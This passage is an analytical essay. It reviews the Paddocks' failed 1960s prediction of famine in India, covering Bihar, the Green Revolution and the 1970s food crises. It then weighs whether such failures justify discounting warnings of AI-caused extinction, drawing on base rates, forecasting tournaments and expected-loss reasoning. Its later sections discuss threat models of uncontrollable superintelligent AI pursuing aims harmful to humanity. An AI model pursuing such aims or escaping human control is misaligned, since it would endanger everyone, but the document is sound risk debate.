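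Revisionists also point out that American officials had reasons to talk up the danger. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes*, a review of the historian Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World*, quotes a Cold War slogan of American aid experts, "Where hunger goes, Communism follows." William Gaud, who ran the US aid agency, first used the term "Green Revolution" publicly in a 1968 speech meant to win support for his budget. These motives make official alarm weaker evidence that a famine was coming, but they don't change how much grain India grew in 1966.

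### Bihar and the relief effort

The state of Bihar came closest to the disaster the Paddocks foresaw. Its farmers normally harvested 7.4 million tons of grain, but only 3.6 million in 1966–67, according to Joshi (2021), *Public Discourse and India’s Green Revolution*. About 13.4 million people lived in the areas affected by famine.

The national government was slow to respond. State governments had a history of declaring famine to get federal money, and national officials distrusted Bihar's reports. In January 1966 Indira Gandhi told an interviewer, "I don't think it's a desperate situation, by any means." The state did not declare famine or scarcity until the spring of 1967, when it did so in district after district. By then the United States was shipping huge amounts of wheat to India, and volunteers in Bihar were serving food to people with ration cards.

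The evidence on deaths in Bihar is too poor to show that independent India could survive a severe drought without heavy loss of life, although many people have since cited Bihar as proof. An international disaster database gives 1.5 million deaths for an Indian drought in 1965, but Our World in Data found nothing to corroborate the figure and rejected it. Official statistics suggest very few extra deaths, but the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna judged those statistics highly deficient. They found little sign of extra deaths but could not rule them out. The economist Jean Drèze, in *Famine Prevention in India*, saw "precious little evidence" for the boast that nobody had starved. It is therefore unclear whether Bihar had a famine, in the sense of a food crisis that sharply raises deaths.

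Maharashtra is a useful comparison because its drought was worst in 1972–73, after American grain shipments had stopped. The state government hired as many as five million people at a time on public works so that they could buy food. Drèze concluded that this had clearly averted famine and that deaths rose only marginally, if at all. Dyson and Maharatna put the extra deaths at 130,000. Drèze also judged that Bihar had suffered considerably more than Maharashtra, based on nutrition surveys and the number of families that had sold land or left home. If that is right, and so is the estimate of 130,000 for Maharashtra, the true toll in Bihar may have been well above 100,000. That would still be far from the famine the Paddocks predicted, and imported grain and relief work are the most likely reasons that Bihar's toll was not much higher.

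It is harder to show that warnings of famine brought about this relief. Johnson threatened to withhold wheat to press India into farm reform, and Joshi argues that protests by ordinary Indians created the sense of crisis that made governments act. Johnson and the protesters were responding to a drought already under way. The Paddocks' book appeared too late to have started the shipments or the new wheat programme. A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it, but the American and Indian governments did roughly the opposite of what the Paddocks recommended.

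Ehrlich's defenders make a similar claim for him. Hansch (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away*, credits Ehrlich's warnings with helping to bring about the US government's Famine Early Warning System. That system may well have saved many lives, but the government created it in the 1980s, too late to explain why famine did not strike India in the 1970s.

### The food crisis of 1972 to 1975

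William Paddock did not think he had been wrong. In 1970 he told his Rotary Club audience that the world could feed its people for the time being, "but not for much longer", according to The Milwaukee Journal. In 1976, after there had been a food crisis, the book came out in a new edition as Paddock and Paddock's *Time of Famines: America and the World Food Crises*, with a new introduction and postscript.

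During the food shortage that began in 1972, TIME reported famine in Ethiopia and the Sahel and wrote that one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. In 1974, a year before the date in the title of *Famine 1975!*, a group called the Environmental Fund made the same argument as the book. It declared that the world was at or near the limit of its ability to feed even its existing population, and that the US government would have to decide which countries to help.

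People did starve. Estimates of deaths range from 500,000 to 1.5 million for the Bangladesh famine of 1974, from 200,000 to 500,000 for Ethiopia, and from almost none to about 100,000 for the Sahel. Garcia argues in *Nature Pleads Not Guilty* (1981) that drought became a catastrophe in the Sahel because the poor were already malnourished and had nothing to fall back on.

The Paddocks deserve some credit for expecting trouble in the early 1970s, given these famines, but little for their reasoning. They recommended sending food aid to Pakistan, whose eastern half became Bangladesh and suffered the decade's deadliest famine, and withholding it from India, which avoided famine on that scale. Ethiopia was not among the seven countries they assessed.

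The economist Martin Ravallion, whose work Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) summarises, found that food prices soared during the famine in Bangladesh without any significant fall in the food available per person. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then raised prices beyond what the poor could pay. The World Peace Foundation also lists the legacy of civil war and an American cut in food aid among the causes. Ó Gráda warns against playing down food supply too much, because famines with no fall in supply are rare and scholars may now underrate the importance of harvests. Still, a price panic after a flood differs from the famine the Paddocks predicted, in which population would outgrow food production over many years.

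India's own difficulties in 1974 are better evidence for the Paddocks, since grain output per person in 1974–75 was a tenth lower than ten years earlier. James Gavan and John Dixon, writing in *Science* in 1975, attributed the crisis largely to distribution, because the available food did not reach the people who needed it. The fall in output suggests that production mattered too. Yet the next harvest set a record of 121 million tons, just as *Time of Famines* went on sale.

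The US Department of Agriculture had expected a recovery of this kind. In December 1974 the Economic Research Service's *World Food Situation and Prospects to 1985* called the causes of the crisis "largely transitory". It predicted a year or two of high prices, then a return to slowly rising food output per person, though serious malnutrition would persist among the poor. This proved a much better forecast than the Paddocks'.

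Hansch defends the pessimists by counting more than 300 million young children who have died of malnutrition in poorer countries since *The Population Bomb*. He also includes India and Haiti among the places where famine has occurred. Deaths on that scale are a terrible failure, and they are easy to overlook in a list of famines. But most of them result from chronic hunger, which was already widespread in 1967. The Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted something much worse on top of it.

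### Which explanations can be true together

Relief and the new wheat are compatible explanations because they apply to different years. In 1966–67 farmers had barely begun to plant the new varieties, so only imports and relief can have kept Bihar's losses down. By 1972 the American shipments had ended, and India faced the next drought with a wheat harvest twice as large as before.

The Green Revolution is also compatible with the idea that the Paddocks were merely early, but this defence has weakened with every decade. Borlaug said in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), that the new crops had provided only a breathing space and that population growth could still undo the gains. Since the 1960s, however, India's population has almost tripled and its food production has more than kept up.

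The strongest revisionist claim, that no mass famine threatened India, rules out the other three explanations. If it is true, there was no famine for wheat or relief to avert, and the Paddocks were wrong about more than the timing. A milder version fits the evidence better. Drought and bad policy caused the emergency of the mid-1960s, relief limited the deaths, and India then needed higher yields to keep feeding a growing population. On this account, the Paddocks mistook two failed monsoons for a trend and assumed that Indian farmers would stop increasing their harvests just as better seed was reaching them.

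## Whether the failure is a reason to doubt warnings about AI

Sceptics cite these forecasts to argue that the public should discount warnings that AI could kill everyone. In the 1960s, people with good credentials confidently predicted a catastrophe, with figures, and were wrong. People with good credentials are now warning about AI, also with figures.

Most people who use failed famine forecasts to cast doubt on warnings about AI cite Ehrlich, not the Paddocks. *How fear of overpopulation transmuted to fear of underpopulation* (Easterbrook, 2026) mentions both *Famine 1975!* and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, but compares them with Elon Musk's worry about falling birth rates, not with warnings about AI.

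### Who makes the argument

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth. The essay describes both men as fatalists with too much reputation at stake to question themselves. It quotes Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster admits that his reason for predicting this was wrong. The author doubts that Yudkowsky would ever name a date by which he would concede.

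Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The editors say they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions before. They list Ehrlich's prediction of starvation and President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s.

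Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, objects to how such forecasts are made. Ehrlich projected exponential growth until it ended in disaster. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) did the same with a computer simulation of the world, and Recht thinks AI forecasters are repeating this method. In his view, the charts and numbers give "illusory objectivity" to social anxieties. But he does not conclude that AI is safe. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what rich companies are trying to build, and he finds those companies' desires frightening. The companies are spending trillions of dollars on this goal, whereas nobody was trying to cause the famine predicted in 1967.

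Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) supports the argument with the longest history. After the First World War, writers and statesmen feared that new weapons would destroy civilization. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and a warming planet, and people now fear AI. When one threat lost credibility, another replaced it. Palladium concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", although it grants that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

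### What a record of false alarms can show

A base rate can turn this history into a number. Imagine 1,000 new developments that might end in catastrophe, of which 20, or 2%, really will. Experts warn about 90% of the real dangers, which makes 18 correct warnings. If they also warn about 10% of the 980 harmless developments, they raise 98 false alarms. Someone who hears a warning then faces a risk of 18 in 116, or about 16%. In general, if experts warn about a share *f* of harmless developments, the risk after a warning is

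(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × *f*).

| Harmless developments that experts warn about | Share of all warnings that are false | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 16% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 98% | 2% |

The sceptics are right that false alarms matter. An expert community that warns about 30% of harmless developments deserves much less attention than one that warns about 10%. But in both cases the great majority of warnings are false, because real catastrophes are rare. A long list of failed predictions therefore does not show whether a community's warning should raise the estimated risk nearly eightfold or triple it.

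In the last row, experts warn about harmless and dangerous developments equally often, so their warnings provide no information and the estimated risk stays at the initial 2%. A warning could lower the estimate below 2% only if experts warned more often about harmless developments than about dangerous ones. Even a terrible record is therefore a reason to ignore the warning and look at the other evidence, but it can't show that the danger is small.

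All of these figures are invented. Nobody has measured the starting risk for AI, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a starting risk of 10% instead of 2%, a warning from the experts in the table's second row would raise the estimated risk to 25%.

### Which cases belong in the record

To estimate how often experts raise false alarms, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and also count the developments that nobody warned about. The sceptics' lists contain warnings chosen because they failed. Scott Alexander made this objection in 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after a critic had compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee. He argued that searching for a failed warning and finding one proves only that at least one exists, which everybody already knew. A warning picked at random would be slightly better evidence. Before using their rule of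 thumb, the sceptics would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Ehrlich drew on the Paddocks, so their two books are closer to one failure than to two. According to Palladium, Ehrlich was later a chief organiser of the campaign to develop and spread the theory of nuclear winter. But the same objection weakens the case for alarm about AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky the central figure of the AI safety community. If many people are worried because they read him, their number adds little support to his argument.

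Some entries are hard to score. Sceptics often cite a supposed prediction in the 1970s of a new ice age. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) that almost no expert made this prediction, and that most scientific papers of the decade predicted warming, which came. The fears of the 1930s are even harder to score. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly by air attack. The war came and aircraft did destroy cities, but civilization survived. Palladium counts the forecast as a failure, noting that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. The forecast would score much better if the test were only whether Baldwin was right to expect a catastrophe.

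The record should also include missed alarms, such as China's famine under Mao. Alexander adds tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed many people before most of the public worried about them. Missed alarms show that the world is more dangerous than the list of warnings suggests, but also that experts are worse at identifying dangers, so counting them does not simply strengthen the case for listening to experts. If the experts in the first row of the table noticed only half of the real dangers, their warnings would raise the risk to 9% instead of 16%, and their silence would be less reassuring.

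Everyone who looks back at history finds that humanity survived, however great the risk of extinction was. The failure of every past prediction of extinction is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low. This does not excuse the Paddocks or Ehrlich, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it. History can still provide some evidence about the risk of extinction. Disasters that kill a tenth of humanity leave survivors to record them, and history should contain more such disasters if new technologies often brought humanity close to extinction.

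A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people heed the warning. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers when the year 2000 began, among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) says programmers prevented that disaster through a decade of repairs. One reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled expecting serious damage anyway, because about half of small businesses had done nothing, and being puzzled when little went wrong. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the right test is whether those who ignored the warning suffered for it. The Paddocks' forecast can't be defended as a warning that people heeded, because the work on Indian wheat began before their book. A decade without an AI catastrophe would count as a success for AI warnings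 only if there were evidence that people acted on them and that the action made a difference.

### Whether AI warnings repeat the Paddocks' mistake

The Paddocks expected farming not to improve. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* similarly criticizes Ehrlich for extending existing trends just as the Green Revolution was changing them. People who warn about AI expect technology to advance very fast, so they are not underestimating it as the Paddocks did.

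They may still be wrong about a trend. Easterbrook calls projecting a curve unaltered far into the future the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend," and rising curves can mislead as badly as flat ones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the world's population to a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The curve reached infinity in November 2026. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), published a few weeks before that date, gave the actual population as about 8.3 billion.

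AI warnings also rest on an assumption much closer to the Paddocks' own. The brothers reviewed the possible remedies for famine and decided that none would come in time. Those who expect AI to kill everyone think AI will improve quickly but methods of controlling it will not keep up. If these methods improve as Indian wheat did, their forecast will fail for much the same reason.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers are likely to succeed in building AI far smarter than any human, that current methods give people very little say over what such an AI would aim for, and that most possible aims would be bad for humanity. In 1967, the remedy for famine already existed in the new wheat. Whether AI developers have a comparable remedy is a technical question that cannot be answered from the history of famine forecasts.

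Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the charge that they are habitual doomsayers. In "Are you just pessimistic?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war. Ehrlich, by comparison, warned about food, pesticides, pollution and nuclear winter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody can predict the future by counting gloomy and happy stories, and that readers should examine the arguments.

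However, Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to the Guardian's reviewer. The reviewer still thinks that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". That is true, but the failed prediction is a good reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence and more to his arguments.

Barnett and his co-authors find those reasons lacking. They expected the book to be full of evidence for its title and say it is not. The title's claim is also conditional, so nobody can check it until someone builds the machine. *Famine 1975!* had a date on its cover, so anyone could check its forecast. People who warn about AI without giving dates avoid being proved wrong in this way, but they also cannot build a record of success.

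It is unclear which past cases warnings about AI should be compared with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rely on theory and expert judgment because the events in question have never happened. The choice of comparison largely determines whether the warnings seem doubtful. No popular prediction that technology would end civilization has come true, but Alexander found plenty of real harm among industrial products whose dangers the public ignored.

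The same disagreement arises over individual people. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* treats the climate campaigner Bill McKibben's concern about AI as one more in a series of apocalyptic warnings. McKibben instead saw the failure to heed early climate warnings as a reason to think carefully about AI. A precise base rate for AI catastrophe is of little use unless someone can defend one reference class over the others.

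### What the forecasters think, and how well they have done

Levy suggests looking at how many experts believe a warning and whether they act as if they do. He thinks people's fascination with the end of the world is some reason to be suspicious of such warnings, but that few people really believe the end is coming without good evidence. He writes that relatively few experts said they were convinced by Ehrlich. This is fair for the prediction of hundreds of millions of deaths, though pessimism about India was more common. Levy thought it was too soon to judge the case of AI.

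Many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but most are far less certain than the Paddocks were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 1,300 of whom answered a question on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard, gave a median of about 50%, so the estimate depends greatly on who is answering. Someone who puts the risk at 5% expects the catastrophe not to happen, so it would hardly count against them if it didn't.

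According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of leading AI companies have put the risk of AI catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to build the technology. They may not fully believe their own figures, or they may think that rivals would build it anyway.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was designed to produce more careful estimates. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, participants worked in teams over four stages and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for the best explanations. Nobody could check a forecast for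 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. This encouraged them to think about opposing views, but it may also have rewarded them for knowing their own group's opinion.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

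Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the probability of extinction by a factor of eight, even after months of discussion. Part of the gap came from different views of how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants gave estimates on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor or transform the economy just as deeply. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of six, so most of the dispute was about what such an AI would do.

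By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6%. One of the tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

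These results count against the idea that experts always exaggerate what AI will do, but they do not show that experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The organisers found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. If a good record over three years does not favor either view of extinction, the failure of the Paddocks' forecast about wheat in the 1970s can hardly favor one.

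### What each kind of error costs

How seriously to take a warning also depends on what would happen if it were true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual rule that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. With 8.3 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 32 million expected deaths and the experts' 3% to about 250 million. Even the sceptical superforecasters' figure is very large, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise be born later. A risk can therefore still be worth reducing after the warning is discounted by a factor of eight.

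This reasoning can justify almost anything if it ignores the harm that acting can do, as Ehrlich's version of Pascal's wager did. Pessimists Archive and Demsas point to India's sterilisation campaign as a harm that came with the fear of overpopulation, though Ehrlich's part in it was limited. Pessimists Archive also objects to a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training powerful AI systems for six months. It argues that such delays would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. Yudkowsky wanted to go further than the letter and have governments destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

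A precaution is worth taking if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss it causes. The expected loss prevented is the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause and by the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The Paddocks' plan does badly by this rule unless the shortage was nearly certain, because cutting off food aid to India could have led to so many deaths. Safety research and outside testing of AI models cause far smaller losses, so a small risk can justify them. An airstrike on a data centre needs much stronger evidence, both that the danger is real and that the strike would reduce it.

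Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a fifty-fifty chance of death from superintelligence would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Few people would disagree at those odds, but the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI more than a hundred times lower. They still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity.
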